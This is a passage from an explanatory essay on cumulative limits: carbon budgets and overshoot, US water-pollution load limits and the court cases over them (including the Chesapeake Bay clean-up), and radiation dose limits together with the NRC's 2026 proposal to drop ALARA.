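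Current removal is far below that scale. The Global Carbon Project calculates that newer methods, excluding conventional ones such as planting trees, remove less each year than fossil fuels emit in 30 minutes. With fossil emissions at 38.2 Gt a year, that is around two million tonnes. At that rate, removing 440 Gt would take about 200,000 years. New and regrowing forests take up far more, but deforestation still releases more than they absorb.

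The arithmetic also assumes that removing a tonne cools the planet as much as emitting a tonne warmed it. Forster and colleagues say this is probably close to true for a small overshoot, but some model studies have found that it holds less well for larger amounts. It may fail because some changes take longer to reverse than to occur. Frozen soil, for example, can lose its carbon within decades of thawing but would need far longer to build it up again. A world that exceeds its carbon budget by 500 Gt and later removes 500 Gt could therefore remain above its temperature limit.

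Even a full return to 1.5 °C would not undo all the damage done in between. The sea would stay higher for centuries because of the melted ice, and species that died out during the hot decades would not come back. Two paths with the same net total in 2100 can do different amounts of damage, so a cap on only the final total misses part of the harm. One remedy is to limit the peak total as well, just as a bank limits an overdraft even if the customer promises to repay it.

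### A total that nobody enforces

The carbon budget for an 83% chance of staying below 1.5 °C was 30 Gt at the start of 2026. The world emitted more than that during the year, and no authority ordered a halt because none has the power to do so.

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments promised to hold warming well below 2 °C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C. The agreement doesn't convert those temperatures into a global emissions total or divide one among countries. Each country sets its own pledge and faces no penalty for missing it. Scientists track emissions against a global total, but they have no power to block emissions that would exceed it. Some governments enforce limits at home, through national budgets or by requiring companies to hold permits for their emissions, but nothing guarantees that these limits add up to a total that fits the temperature goal.

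Because countries have not agreed how to divide the carbon budget, none has clearly exceeded its share, and none is obliged to remove a specific number of tonnes of carbon dioxide to make up for an excess.

The agreement also doesn't specify how to measure current warming or how to decide whether the world has reached a given level, as Forster and colleagues point out. They estimate human-caused warming at 1.24 °C averaged over ten years and 1.37 °C for 2025 alone. The ten-year average smooths out unusual years but lags by about five years, so people relying on it would learn that warming had passed 1.5 °C only well after it happened.

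By late 2026 the official discussion had moved from avoiding a breach of 1.5 °C to limiting it. In October the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) called exceeding that level "imminent and unavoidable", according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). The lowest path that UNEP still considers possible has warming peaking at about 1.7 to 1.8 °C around mid-century and returning to 1.5 °C by 2100. The research group Climate Analytics describes a similar path in *Way back from climate overshoot is clear, feasible and necessary*, with a peak of 1.7 °C, a rapid phase-out of fossil fuels and deep cuts in methane.

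UNEP's path requires global greenhouse gas emissions to fall 18% by 2030 and 45% by 2035. If every country fully kept its current pledges, emissions would fall 5 to 8% by 2030 and 11 to 15% by 2035, compared with 2025.

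## Pollutant load limits: dividing a total among sources

American regulators routinely divide up the pollution that a river may receive, whereas countries have never agreed how to divide a carbon budget. By 2010 the regulators had completed more than 40,000 pollution limits called total maximum daily loads (TMDLs), according to EPA's *Chesapeake Bay TMDL Executive Summary* (2010). Each TMDL limits the rate at which a pollutant enters the water, which is enough to protect the water if the pollutant washes out or breaks down quickly. Dividing the limit among sewage works, factories, towns and farms is the harder part, because regulators can fine some of them for exceeding their share but can only encourage others to stay within it.

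### From a standard to kilograms a day

Under the Clean Water Act, each state decides what its waters are for, such as swimming or fishing, and adopts quality standards that protect those uses. Every two years it lists the waters that fail. For each pollutant behind a failure, it works out how much can enter the water without breaching the standard, and then divides that amount:

TMDL = point-source allocations + diffuse-source allocations + margin of safety

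A *point source* releases pollution through an identifiable outlet, such as the pipe from a sewage works. A *diffuse source* has no single outlet, as when rain washes fertiliser off fields across a valley. Natural background pollution counts towards the diffuse sources' share of the total limit.

Suppose a river flows at 10 cubic metres per second and the standard allows 0.1 milligrams of phosphorus per litre, which is the same as 0.1 grams per cubic metre. Grumbles (2006), in *Establishing TMDL "Daily" Loads in Light of the Decision*, a memo to EPA's regional offices, describes how to turn a concentration into a load: multiply it by the day's flow and a conversion factor. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so 864,000 cubic metres of water pass each day, and the river can carry

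864,000 × 0.1 = 86,400 grams, or 86.4 kg of phosphorus a day

A 10% margin of safety takes 8.6 kg of this and leaves 77.8 kg to share. The regulator might divide it like this:

| Share | Type | kg a day |
|---|---|---|
| Sewage works | point | 30.0 |
| Town storm drains | point | 10.0 |
| Farms | diffuse | 27.8 |
| Natural background | diffuse | 10.0 |
| Margin of safety | unallocated | 8.6 |
| Total | | 86.4 |

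The total depends on the weather. If the flow drops to 3 cubic metres per second in a dry summer, the river can carry only 26 kg a day, less than the sewage works alone may release. After a storm, the flow might reach 40 cubic metres per second, which would raise the capacity to 346 kg a day, but the same rain washes much more phosphorus off the fields. Grumbles therefore allows a TMDL to vary with the season or the day's flow. A regulator who prefers a single number has to choose one that protects the river in the worst conditions.

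### Two kinds of margin

The 8.6 kg in the table is an *explicit* margin, which the regulator calculates and leaves unallocated. An *implicit* margin comes from cautious assumptions in the calculation. If the analyst had assumed a flow of 9 cubic metres per second instead of 10, the capacity would have been 77.8 kg, and the regulator could have allocated all of it and still given the sources the same total.

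The two margins are equally large, but only the explicit one is easy to see. A later team that replaces the cautious flow figure with a more accurate one could remove the implicit margin without noticing. The explicit margin's visibility is also a weakness, because a company that wants to open a factory can point to 8.6 kg that nobody is using. On the US east coast, EPA's *Chesapeake Bay TMDLs* (2010) uses an implicit margin for nitrogen and phosphorus and an explicit one for sediment.

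The Clean Water Act requires the margin to account for gaps in knowledge about how limits on discharges affect water quality. The margin doesn't have to cover the risk that sources exceed their shares. If the farms in the example release 50 kg a day instead of 27.8, the total reaches 100 kg, which uses up the margin and exceeds the river's capacity by 13.6 kg.

### Does "daily" mean daily?

Although these limits are called "total maximum daily loads", regulators often wrote them for a season or a year. This practice led to a legal dispute over the Anacostia, which flows through Washington, D.C., and was one of the ten most polluted rivers in the country. The river failed two standards because pollutants had consumed oxygen that fish needed, and the water was too murky for plants to get enough light.

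EPA approved a yearly limit for the first problem and set a seasonal limit for the second. The seasonal limit was meant to bring suspended solids down to an average of 15 milligrams per litre over the growing season, which required a 77% cut, according to the district court's opinion in *Friends of the Earth*. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, had sued because neither limit was daily.

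A limit on the average allows high peaks. If the growing season lasts 200 days, the river could have 10 milligrams per litre on 190 of them and 110 on the other ten, and still average 15. Earthjustice, the legal organisation that represented the group, argues in *Court Ruling Calls for Stronger Daily Pollution Limits into Anacostia River* that such peaks kill fish and create unsafe levels of bacteria.

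EPA replied that some pollutants cause harm slowly. Certain discharges might use up oxygen over a year, and murky water stunts plants if it blocks the light for much of a growing season. A river could therefore tolerate a large discharge on one day if the total for the season or year stayed low. The district court accepted EPA's reading in 2004. AMSA, an association of sewerage agencies, welcomed the ruling as a clear victory in its *Legal Alert 04-10* (2004).

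The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reversed that decision in *Friends of the Earth v. EPA* (2006). "Daily means daily, nothing else," the judges wrote, adding that Congress could easily have written "daily, seasonal, or annual" if it had meant that. EPA's point about slow pollutants might be good policy, but the agency would have to take it to Congress. A simpler remedy was for EPA to revise its own 1978 declaration that all pollutants were "suitable" for daily loads, since the Act requires daily loads only for suitable pollutants.

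Parts of Washington have *combined sewers*, which carry sewage and rainwater in the same pipes and overflow in heavy storms. The local sewer authority objected that daily limits would force it to build separate pipes at prohibitive cost. The judges answered that it would need to do so only if the daily limits had to be so low that any storm would break them, and that the record contained no evidence of this.

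The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, had already reached the opposite conclusion in *NRDC v. Muszynski* (2001), a case about yearly nutrient limits for New York reservoirs. It held that reading "daily" literally would be absurd, since another period may work better for some pollutants. But it also required EPA to explain why a year was the right period for these reservoirs.

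The table sorts the harms in these cases by how quickly they happen.

| Harm | Time it takes | Period that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe bacteria for swimmers; sudden loss of oxygen that kills fish | hours to days | a day |
| Murky water that stunts plants | weeks to months | the growing season |
| Nutrients that feed algae in a reservoir | months | a year |

One pollutant can belong in more than one row. Sewage that uses up oxygen may suffocate fish overnight after a storm, while smaller discharges of it may slowly lower the oxygen level over the year. A river may therefore need both a daily and a yearly limit for the same pollutant.

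EPA ended up recommending roughly that. The sewer authority asked the Supreme Court to take the case, but the Justice Department's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition* argued against the request. While the two courts still disagreed, Grumbles recommended that every TMDL include daily figures and said that it could also give weekly, monthly, seasonal or yearly ones. EPA still didn't think the law required a uniform 24-hour limit. EPA's *Options for Expressing Daily Loads in TMDLs* (2007) told regulators they needn't fundamentally change how they calculate the limits. It added that they cannot always judge sediment by the day, and that they may need to give a range of daily values, such as a median and a maximum.

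The daily and yearly figures serve different purposes, so using both is not just a way round the ruling. Suppose a lake can take 3,650 kg of phosphorus a year, an average of 10 kg a day, and that 60 kg can safely enter on a stormy day. A daily maximum of 10 kg would forbid harmless storm discharges, while one of 60 kg would allow 21,900 kg a year, six times what the lake can take. Setting a daily limit of 60 kg and a yearly limit of 3,650 kg avoids both problems.

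That works only if both figures are binding on someone. Grumbles also said that the limits in a discharger's permit need not be daily, even if the TMDL is. A permit with only a yearly limit could still allow the peaks that Friends of the Earth had sued over. Malinsky (2007) argues in *Balancing the Pollution Budget After Friends of the Earth v. EPA* that the Washington court's reading should prevail, partly because it serves the Act's goals better.

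### Shares that bind and shares that don't

A town or factory that discharges through a pipe needs a permit, and the limits in the permit must be consistent with its share of the TMDL. Under the Act, each violation can cost up to $25,000 a day, and even a negligent one can lead to prosecution.

Many diffuse sources need no such permit. EPA relies instead on subsidies, voluntary programmes and any rules the states adopt. Before it approves a TMDL that covers both kinds of source, it has to find "reasonable assurance" that both will make their cuts, but this is a judgement about a plan and doesn't oblige any particular farmer to act.

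When the farms in the example release 50 kg a day, the regulator's most reliable response is to tighten the permits of the sewage works and the town. Those two would have to cut their combined discharge from 40 kg to 26.4 kg to bring the river back to its capacity, and to 17.8 kg to restore the margin of safety. They would be offsetting pollution they didn't cause. If the farms released another 18 kg, even closing the sewage works and the drains wouldn't restore the margin.

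Until 2025, regulators could also protect the total by writing into a permit that the holder must not contribute to a breach of the water quality standard, even if its discharges stayed within the permit's other limits. The U.S. Supreme Court ended this practice by five votes to four in *City and County of San Francisco, California v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2025).

The case concerned a plant that treats sewage and stormwater for about 250,000 residents and discharges into the Pacific. In 2019 its renewed permit added two conditions, one against any discharge that contributed to a violation of a water quality standard and the other against any discharge that created pollution or a nuisance as defined by California law. San Francisco objected that it could follow every specific instruction in the permit and still face enormous penalties.

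The majority held that EPA must tell a discharger what to do or how much it may release, and can't simply make it responsible for the quality of the water. Justice Alito gave two main reasons besides the wording of the Act. First, the Act protects anyone who complies with a permit from further liability, and this protection would mean little if compliance depended on how clean the water was. Second, dozens or hundreds of dischargers may share one body of water, and the Act provides no method for deciding which of them caused a breach. Before 1972, the authorities had to start with a polluted river and work out who had polluted it. They began only one enforcement action before 1970, according to a Senate committee report cited in the dissent.

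Justice Barrett, writing for the four dissenters, thought people set limits by result all the time. A company may tell each branch to stay within its budget and leave the manager to decide how. A discharger could challenge in court any condition that was unfair or impossible to follow.

Barrett's comparison supports assigning a numerical share better than it supports the conditions in San Francisco's permit. A branch manager can see what the branch has spent, but a sewage works on a busy river can't tell from its own records whether the river will meet the standard, because that also depends on other dischargers. The comparison fits San Francisco's plant better, since it was the only discharger in its part of the ocean. The majority replied that the Act can't mean one thing for a single discharger and another for several.

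The ruling leaves numerical limits in place and makes them more important. If every permit holder on a river complies and the water still fails its standard, regulators can't penalise any of them for the result. They have to recalculate the shares and revise the permits, which takes time and staff. Jones Day's *U.S. Supreme Court Limits EPA Clean Water Act Permitting Authority* (2025), a law firm's commentary, notes that about a third of permit renewals were already backlogged. Alito wrote that water quality would not suffer if EPA did its work, which assumes that the agency can set the shares correctly and fix mistakes promptly.

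### The Chesapeake Bay, 2010 to 2025

The largest TMDL covers the Chesapeake Bay and the 64,000 square miles that drain into it, across six states and the District of Columbia. In the bay, nitrogen and phosphorus feed algal blooms that use up oxygen and create dead zones where fish and shellfish can't survive. Sediment blocks light and smothers life on the bottom.

In 2010 EPA limited how much nitrogen, phosphorus and sediment could reach the Chesapeake Bay from its watershed each year. The limits were 185.9 million pounds of nitrogen, a 25% cut; 12.5 million pounds of phosphorus, a 24% cut; and 6.45 billion pounds of sediment, a 20% cut. They combine smaller limits for 92 separate parts of the Bay, and EPA published both yearly and daily shares.

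EPA first divided the totals by state and river basin, on the principle that the basins contributing most to the Bay's problems should do most to solve them. It allotted Pennsylvania 73.9 million pounds of the nitrogen, Virginia 53.4 million, Maryland 39.1 million and the other four jurisdictions 19.5 million combined. Each jurisdiction then proposed how to divide its share among its own sources. Pennsylvania has the largest share but no shoreline on the Bay, so its farmers pay for cleanup that benefits people downstream.

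EPA found that only two of the seven initial plans would meet the nitrogen and phosphorus limits even if fully carried out, and that none gave enough assurance that the cuts would happen. It responded with "backstops", tighter limits on sewage works and other sources that needed federal permits. After the states improved their plans, EPA withdrew most of the backstops. Farm groups sued to overturn the whole limit, but the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania ruled for EPA in *American Farm Bureau Federation et al v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2013).

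The states were to have every necessary measure in place by the end of 2025, and enough of them by 2017 to achieve 60% of the cuts. By 2017, they had exceeded their targets for phosphorus and sediment but missed the nitrogen target by 15 million pounds, according to the Augusta Free Press article *Chesapeake Bay restoration targets exceeded for phosphorus, sediment*.

The final results came out in August 2026, in the Chesapeake Bay Program's *Chesapeake Bay watershed jurisdictions continue working toward nitrogen and phosphorus goals*. (The programme is the partnership of states and federal agencies that runs the clean-up. Its current baseline and goals differ from those in the 2010 document, so the figures below shouldn't be compared with the earlier ones.)

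| Pollutant, per year | 2009 | 2025 | Goal | Share of the cut achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen, million pounds | 297.1 | 252.7 | 219.5 | 57% |
| Phosphorus, million pounds | 16.8 | 13.2 | 12.8 | 90% |
| Sediment, billion pounds | 18.8 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 100% |

Nitrogen pollution in Chesapeake Bay was still 33.2 million pounds (about 15,000 tonnes) a year over the goal. That is 15% too much, so a 10% margin of safety would not have covered it. SEJ's *Decades Later, Big Gap Persists For Key Chesapeake Bay Pollution Goals* (2026) reported that the clean-up had missed all three of its deadlines.

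Most of the progress came from sources with permits. Upgrades to sewage works produced 64% of the nitrogen cuts since 2009, or about 28 million pounds a year. All other sources combined cut 16 million pounds a year, and the cuts still needed are twice that amount. In Pennsylvania, more than 90% of the remaining cuts must come from 30,000 farms, according to the Royal Examiner, a Virginia news outlet.

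Permits probably helped, but a few hundred sewage works are also easier to find, measure and upgrade than tens of thousands of farms, and public money paid for some of the upgrades. The states' results also varied widely under the same federal law. Maryland achieved 99% of its nitrogen goal, according to the Maryland Governor's Office's *Governor Moore Announces Maryland Achieves Nearly All of 2025 Chesapeake Bay Restoration*. Diffuse sources provided the largest cuts between 2020 and 2025, so progress without federal permits is possible, though it came late.

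In 2010 EPA said that if a state fell behind, it might require permits for unregulated sources, demand larger pollution cuts from sewage works or redirect grants. Downstream governments thought it used these powers too little. The Royal Examiner reports that Virginia, Maryland, Delaware and the District of Columbia sued EPA in 2020 for failing to enforce the Bay limit.

Water quality has improved less than the loads. In 2021–23 the Bay met 29.4% of its standards for oxygen, clarity and algae, slightly less than in the previous assessment, according to the Southern Maryland Chronicle's *Chesapeake Bay Sees Nutrient Drop Water Quality Steady* (2025). One reason may be that the percentages in the table come from a model, which estimates how much pollution each new practice prevents. A state can therefore get credit for planting trees along a stream before anyone can detect a change in the Bay,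 and perhaps even if the Bay never changes. *Evaluation of management efforts to reduce nutrient and sediment contributions*, a review, found that the large sums spent on farm and urban runoff had not yet produced the expected improvement in the water.

After the earlier agreements of 1987, 2000 and 2014 fell short, the governors, the mayor of Washington and the head of EPA approved a revised one in 2025. The states will work towards the existing targets until 2030, by which time the partners will have revised them using newer models and measurements. The states will then have until 2040 to meet the new targets. At the average pace since 2009, they would reach the present nitrogen goal in about 2037, so the 2040 date is achievable if the revised target isn't much stricter. Under the revised dates, no one has to make up for the nitrogen released above the goal in the meantime.

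In September 2026 President Trump revoked the 2009 executive order that had guided the federal part of the Chesapeake Bay clean-up, and told agencies to focus on direct projects in the areas of highest need (Jones 2026, *Executive Order 14428 and Chesapeake Bay Water*). The pollution limit rests on the Clean Water Act, which an executive order can't repeal. Federal regulators said in November that they were not withdrawing from the clean-up (Willis 2026, *After Trump order targeted Chesapeake Bay cleanup, feds say they remain committed*).

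## Radiation dose limits: a long total with a yearly ceiling

A radiation dose limit applies to one person, unlike the Chesapeake Bay limit, which regulators had to divide among thousands of sources. A cancer caused by radiation may appear decades after the exposure, so the ICRP started from a tolerable dose for a whole working life and broke it into periods short enough for an employer to check.

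### From a working life to a single year

The ICRP looked for a risk that radiation workers could tolerate, meaning one just short of unacceptable. It compared several possible doses for a full working life, according to the Health Physics Society's *What is the basis for the ICRP limit* (2010). For each dose it estimated the chance of dying from the exposure, the years of life such a death would cost, and how much the risk of dying would rise at each age. It settled on about 1 sievert (Sv), which is 1,000 mSv. Over a working life of about 50 years, that gives

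1,000 mSv ÷ 50 years = 20 mSv a year

To allow some flexibility, the ICRP averages the 20 mSv over five years and permits up to 50 mSv in any one of them.

A widely used estimate is that each sievert adds about five percentage points to a person's risk of dying of cancer, so a worker who received the full 1 Sv would face a substantial extra risk. For comparison, about 20% of Americans die of solid cancers. A different committee could reasonably have chosen a total half as high, because nothing in biology changes at 1 Sv. The ICRP's own limit was 50 mSv a year from 1977 until it adopted the present one in 1990.

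The limit for the public is 1 mSv a year. Receiving that dose every year for 70 years would raise a person's risk of fatal cancer by about 0.35 percentage points, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework* (2026). The NRC describes yearly limits on cancer risk as "essentially fractionated lifetime totals" and says regulators use them because a person's lifetime exposure is impractical to measure.

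### Why adding doses makes sense

Adding up doses makes sense if risk is proportional to dose, however small the dose is. This assumption is called the *linear no-threshold* (LNT) model. If each millisievert adds the same risk *a*, three doses together add

aD₁ + aD₂ + aD₃ = a(D₁ + D₂ + D₃)

so only the total matters. The model treats the risk as a stock with no decay. A dose received at 20 still counts in full at 60.

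If radiation did harm only above a yearly threshold, the total dose could be misleading. Suppose the threshold were 10 mSv. Ten years at 9 mSv would then be harmless, although they add up to 90 mSv, while a single year at 50 mSv would be harmful.

The model also implies that sharing a job among more workers does not reduce the expected number of deaths. If a repair exposes workers to 200 mSv in total, four people could receive 50 mSv each or ten could receive 20 mSv each. Each of the ten runs a smaller risk, but the expected number of deaths is 0.01 in both cases. Limits on individual doses do not cap the combined dose, and the NRC reports that plants sometimes bring in extra workers to keep each person below the limits.

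The main evidence for the model comes from survivors of the atomic bombs dropped on Japan. Above about 100 milligrays, which for gamma rays is about 100 mSv, their risk of solid cancer rises in proportion to dose. At lower doses, chance variation and small biases increasingly hide any effect. Suppose 10,000 people each receive 10 mSv. The model predicts five cancer deaths on top of about 2,000 that would happen anyway. Chance alone typically moves the 2,000 up or down by about 40, so even a large study could easily miss the additional five.

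Cells repair damaged DNA, and some adapt after a small dose, so low doses may do less harm per millisievert than high ones. Many risk estimates allow for this. But a threshold below which radiation does no harm would require repair that never fails, or single tracks of radiation that can't do any damage. *Issues in Interpreting Epidemiologic Studies* (2020), an analysis of low-dose data that the NRC cites, concluded that any threshold would be no higher than 10 mSv.

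A more radical view, called *hormesis*, is that small doses are good for people. In 2015 three petitions asked the NRC to drop the LNT model, double the worker limit to 100 mSv a year, and let the public receive as much as workers. The NRC refused in 2021 because it found no compelling evidence for hormesis as a basis for regulation, and no authoritative scientific advisory body supported it.

The case for adding doses is therefore stronger for a long career near the limit than for very small exposures. A worker who receives 20 mSv a year reaches 100 mSv after five years, within the range where data from the bomb survivors show an effect. But the survivors received their doses almost at once, so the worker's risk may be somewhat lower. For someone who receives a tenth of a millisievert, the model's risk estimate is a cautious guess.

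### Damage with a threshold

Radiation can also kill enough cells to injure tissue, for example by burning the skin. This happens only above a threshold dose, and the injury gets worse as the dose rises. Spreading the dose out helps because the body can repair some of the damage between exposures.

A limit on effective dose doesn't prevent skin injuries, because effective dose gives little weight to the skin. A worker could burn a hand badly and still be within 20 mSv for the year. The ICRP therefore sets separate yearly limits of 500 mSv for the skin, averaged over any square centimetre, and 500 mSv for the hands and feet, according to ICRPaedia. These limits have no five-year or lifetime total, which fits a harm that heals between exposures.

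The lens of the eye is harder to classify. Scientists used to treat cataracts as a threshold effect, caused only by high doses. Newer evidence suggests that they can occur at lower doses than previously thought, and perhaps at random, as cancer does. The ICRP now recommends the same limit for the lens as for the whole body, but the US limit for the lens is still 150 mSv a year. The NRC defends it partly on the grounds that 150 mSv is less than half of the ICRP's estimated threshold of about 500 mSv. That comparison covers only a single year. If the damage accumulates, a worker at the US limit would pass 500 mSv in the fourth year, while a worker at the ICRP's average limit of 20 mSv a year would take 25 years to reach it.

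### Other ways to limit a career

The table compares six designs. The maximum assumes that someone works from age 18 to 65 and always receives the highest dose the rule allows, which hardly anyone does. The last column uses the estimate of five percentage points per sievert.

| Design | Main rule | Most in one year, mSv | Most in a career, mSv | Added risk of fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older US rule | total of 50 mSv for each year of age past 18 | 50 planned; 100–150 in retrospect | 2,350 | 12 points |
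| Current US rule | 50 mSv a year | 50 | 2,350 | 12 points |
| ICRP | 100 mSv in five years | 50 | 1,000 | 5 points |
| US age-based guideline | total of 10 mSv for each year of age | 50 | 650 | 3 points |
| NASA | 600 mSv in a career | no separate limit on effective dose | 600 | 3 points |
| Germany | 400 mSv in a career | 20 in a normal year | 400 | 2 points |

The older US formula, 5 rem × (age − 18), appears in *Maximum Permissible Dose Equivalent for Occupational Exposure*, a page from the US workplace safety agency OSHA that reprints a 1975 table. (One *rem* is 10 mSv.) The allowance grew every year whether or not the person worked with radiation, like a token bucket with no maximum size. Someone who first worked with radiation at 38 already had 1,000 mSv available, and only the yearly limits stopped them from using it quickly.

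In 1993 the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, an American advisory body, issued the later guideline, which limits a worker's total dose in mSv to ten times their age. Someone who starts at 18 and receives 50 mSv a year reaches the limit after four and a half years, at 225 mSv. After that, their total can rise by only 10 mSv a year.

Germany sets an explicit lifetime limit of 400 mSv. A worker who receives 20 mSv every year reaches it after 20 years, perhaps with half a career still to go. To avoid ending careers abruptly, the authorities can then permit further exposure of up to 10 mSv a year, if the worker agrees.

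Since 2022, NASA has limited astronauts to 600 mSv over a career, regardless of age or sex. It chose the dose it calculated would give a 35-year-old woman about a 3% risk of dying from radiation-induced cancer. Separate short-term limits protect astronauts from acute injury, but the system is close to a pure lifetime cap, which makes sense for people who may receive most of their career dose on a few long missions.

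The current US rule has no five-year average. The NRC declined to adopt the ICRP's new limit in 1991, citing its own regulatory experience. In 2012 the commissioners rejected a staff proposal to prepare a case for lowering the worker limit. The agency dropped a wider update of its radiation rules in 2016, after most commenters doubted that the benefits would justify the cost.

If a country counts the ICRP's five years in fixed blocks, the limit has the same loophole at the reset as any other fixed window. In the line below, each number is one year's dose in mSv, and the bar marks the reset:

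0 + 0 + 0 + 50 + 50 | 50 + 50 + 0 + 0 + 0

Each block totals 100 mSv, but the four consecutive years around the reset total 200 mSv. A rolling five-year window would allow only 100. If the LNT model is right, the loophole does little damage, since 200 mSv in four years carries the same cancer risk as 20 mSv a year for ten years. It matters more for a contractor who works with radiation for only those four years and receives twice what the average was meant to allow.

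### When a limit becomes a target

If the limit is the only rule, an employer who may expose workers to 20 mSv a year has little reason to aim for 5 mSv. The ICRP therefore adds a second duty to keep doses below the limit "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Under the LNT model, every avoided millisievert reduces risk, so stopping at the limit would be arbitrary. *Principles of Radiological Protection* (2013), from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, explains that dose limits are neither permissible doses nor a line between safety and danger.

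Applying the word "reasonably" requires putting a price on avoided radiation dose. In the NRC's standard cost test, avoiding one *person-rem* is worth $5,200 in 2014 dollars. A person-rem is 10 mSv to one person, or 1 mSv to each of ten people. Suppose a shield costs $20,000 and would spare three workers 5 mSv each. That is 1.5 person-rem, worth $7,800, so the employer could reasonably do without the shield. If it would spare ten workers 5 mSv each, the benefit would be $26,000 and the employer should buy it.

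According to the NRC, American workers rarely receive even a small fraction of the dose limits. It credits employers' efforts to reduce doses, generally under ALARA. For workers at least, employers haven't treated the limit as a target. Better equipment and the threat of lawsuits may also have helped, so it is hard to say how much the rule achieved by itself.

ALARA has the opposite weakness, in that it sets no clear point at which to stop reducing doses. An inspector can compare a worker's recorded dose with 50 mSv, but whether the employer could reasonably have achieved 3 mSv instead of 4 is open to argument. The NRC now says that companies often reduce doses simply because they can, at a cost far above the agency's own benchmark, and that enforcement can be inconsistent. Critics quoted by AIP, the American Institute of Physics, similarly complain that the practice has become one of minimising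 dose without weighing the risks.

### Emergencies and other exceptions

Dose limits apply only to planned work. In an emergency, authorities use *reference levels*, which are more flexible. The ICRP advises that authorities may relax the normal restriction for informed volunteers who are saving lives or trying to prevent a catastrophe.

Japan did this in March 2011, after a tsunami disabled the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Within days the government raised the emergency limit for workers from 100 to 250 mSv. Under the old limit, experienced crews could have used up their allowance and had to leave while the reactors were still overheating. Six workers exceeded the higher limit. The most exposed received about 680 mSv, mostly from radioactive iodine he breathed in. The government restored the 100 mSv limit for most workers in December 2011 and for the last group of specialists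 in April 2012.

A dose of 250 mSv adds a little over one percentage point to the risk of fatal cancer and is too low to cause radiation sickness. Allowing workers to receive that dose in order to prevent a much larger release was probably justified. But raising a limit in the middle of a disaster pressures workers to accept the new one and makes limits look negotiable. Since 2016, Japanese rules have set the 250 mSv emergency limit in advance, for workers with special training.

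American rules allow a worker to receive up to twice the yearly limit in one year for unusual planned jobs, under an exception called a *planned special exposure*. The extra dose over a lifetime is capped at five times the yearly limit, and the employer must first establish the worker's lifetime dose history. No employer has reported using the exception since the NRC created it in 1991. The NRC attributes this to the paperwork, and employers have found it easier to add shielding or share the work among more people.

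### The American revision of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both the LNT model and ALARA. He called the model "flawed" in Executive Order 14300, as the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* notes. He also told the agency to consider "determinate" limits, doses below which regulators would treat radiation as safe. The Department of Energy, which has its own radiation rules, dropped ALARA in January 2026 without a direct replacement, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

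The NRC published its proposal on 15 July 2026 (National Law Review, *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules*, 2026). The agency kept the linear model as the best available basis for radiation protection. Despite the order, it concluded that current science doesn't support a safe threshold for cancer, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). But it proposed to remove ALARA from its regulations. The table shows the main changes.

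| Subject | Current rule | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 50 mSv a year | the same, but up to 100 mSv in one year if the worker has unused dose |
| Public | 1 mSv a year | the same, with higher limits possible case by case |
| Public, outside controlled areas | 0.02 mSv in any hour | no hourly limit |
| Public dose from a site's radioactive releases | 0.1 mSv a year, for air emissions at many sites | 0.25 mSv a year |
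| Doses below the limits | ALARA | a "graded approach" |

Under the graded approach, employers take more precautions as the expected dose rises. Current rules require radiation training for workers expected to receive more than 1 mSv a year, and employers must monitor the doses of those expected to receive more than 5 mSv. The NRC plans guidance that would accept the $5,200 test as one way to decide which further measures are worth taking.

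The proposal would also add a five-year total to American rules, but as a way to exceed the yearly limit. An employer would start with 250 mSv and subtract the worker's dose over the current year and the previous four. The worker could then receive what was left, up to 100 mSv in the current year. Past doses would lower that ceiling only if they had averaged more than 37.5 mSv a year over the previous four years. Few workers receive anything like that much, so almost everyone would qualify for the full 100 mSv in a single year, which is the amount the ICRP allows over five years.

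On the hourly limit, the NRC argues that a member of the public could receive the whole yearly 1 mSv in an instant with minimal effect on safety, so the rate doesn't matter. That follows from the linear model, since 1 mSv is far too little to injure tissue. But an hourly limit can also serve as an early warning. At 0.02 mSv an hour, someone standing near a faulty source would take 50 hours to reach the yearly limit, which gives the operator time to find the fault. The NRC responds that operators can keep such limits voluntarily.

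The main dispute is whether doses will rise once the duty to reduce them has gone. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the agency was "just removing the ambiguity" (McDermott 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, Associated Press). The NRC points out that the limits stay the same and existing operators needn't change their programmes. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk*, objects that the agency is weakening protections while confirming the science behind them.

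If risk is proportional to dose all the way down, reducing a worker's dose from 40 to 20 mSv lowers the risk as much as reducing it from 60 to 40. The critics are right that this is in tension with the NRC's position. The NRC defines the graded approach as a way to make sure that doses don't exceed the limit, and it states that reducing public doses below the limit isn't in itself necessary for safety. The $5,200 test would preserve much of ALARA's purpose if employers had to use it, but the guidance would offer it only as one acceptable method. The NRC's argument about clarity is better, since a fixed price is easier to apply consistently than the word "reasonable", but the NRC could have kept the ALARA duty and written the price into the rule.

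The expected savings are small. In its draft analysis, the NRC estimates them at about $9.5 million a year for the whole industry, excluding benefits it couldn't quantify. The largest effect may be on companies designing new reactors, because they have no existing programme to keep and could plan for higher doses from the start.

In July 2026 the NRC expected to finish its radiation rule "in the coming months", and comments closed on 31 August. Its first major change to reactor regulations under the order, completed in October, concerned the use of government test data in licence applications (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). The NRC had apparently not issued a final radiation rule by mid-November, so ALARA remained in its regulations.

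## Accounting: what is charged, when and to whom

A nuclear worker's dose for the year may include gamma rays from a pipe, radioactive dust in the lungs, and exposure at another plant in March. Before comparing the total with a limit, someone has to convert these exposures to one unit, assign each to a year, fill any gaps in the record, and attribute the result to the right person. Carbon accounts require the same decisions. Each decision can change the total a great deal, even if the limit stays the same.

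### Adding unlike things

The calculation of effective dose starts from the *absorbed dose*, the energy that radiation deposits in each kilogram of tissue, measured in milligrays (mGy). The analyst multiplies it by one factor for the type of radiation and another for the organ's share of the overall risk, and then adds up the results:

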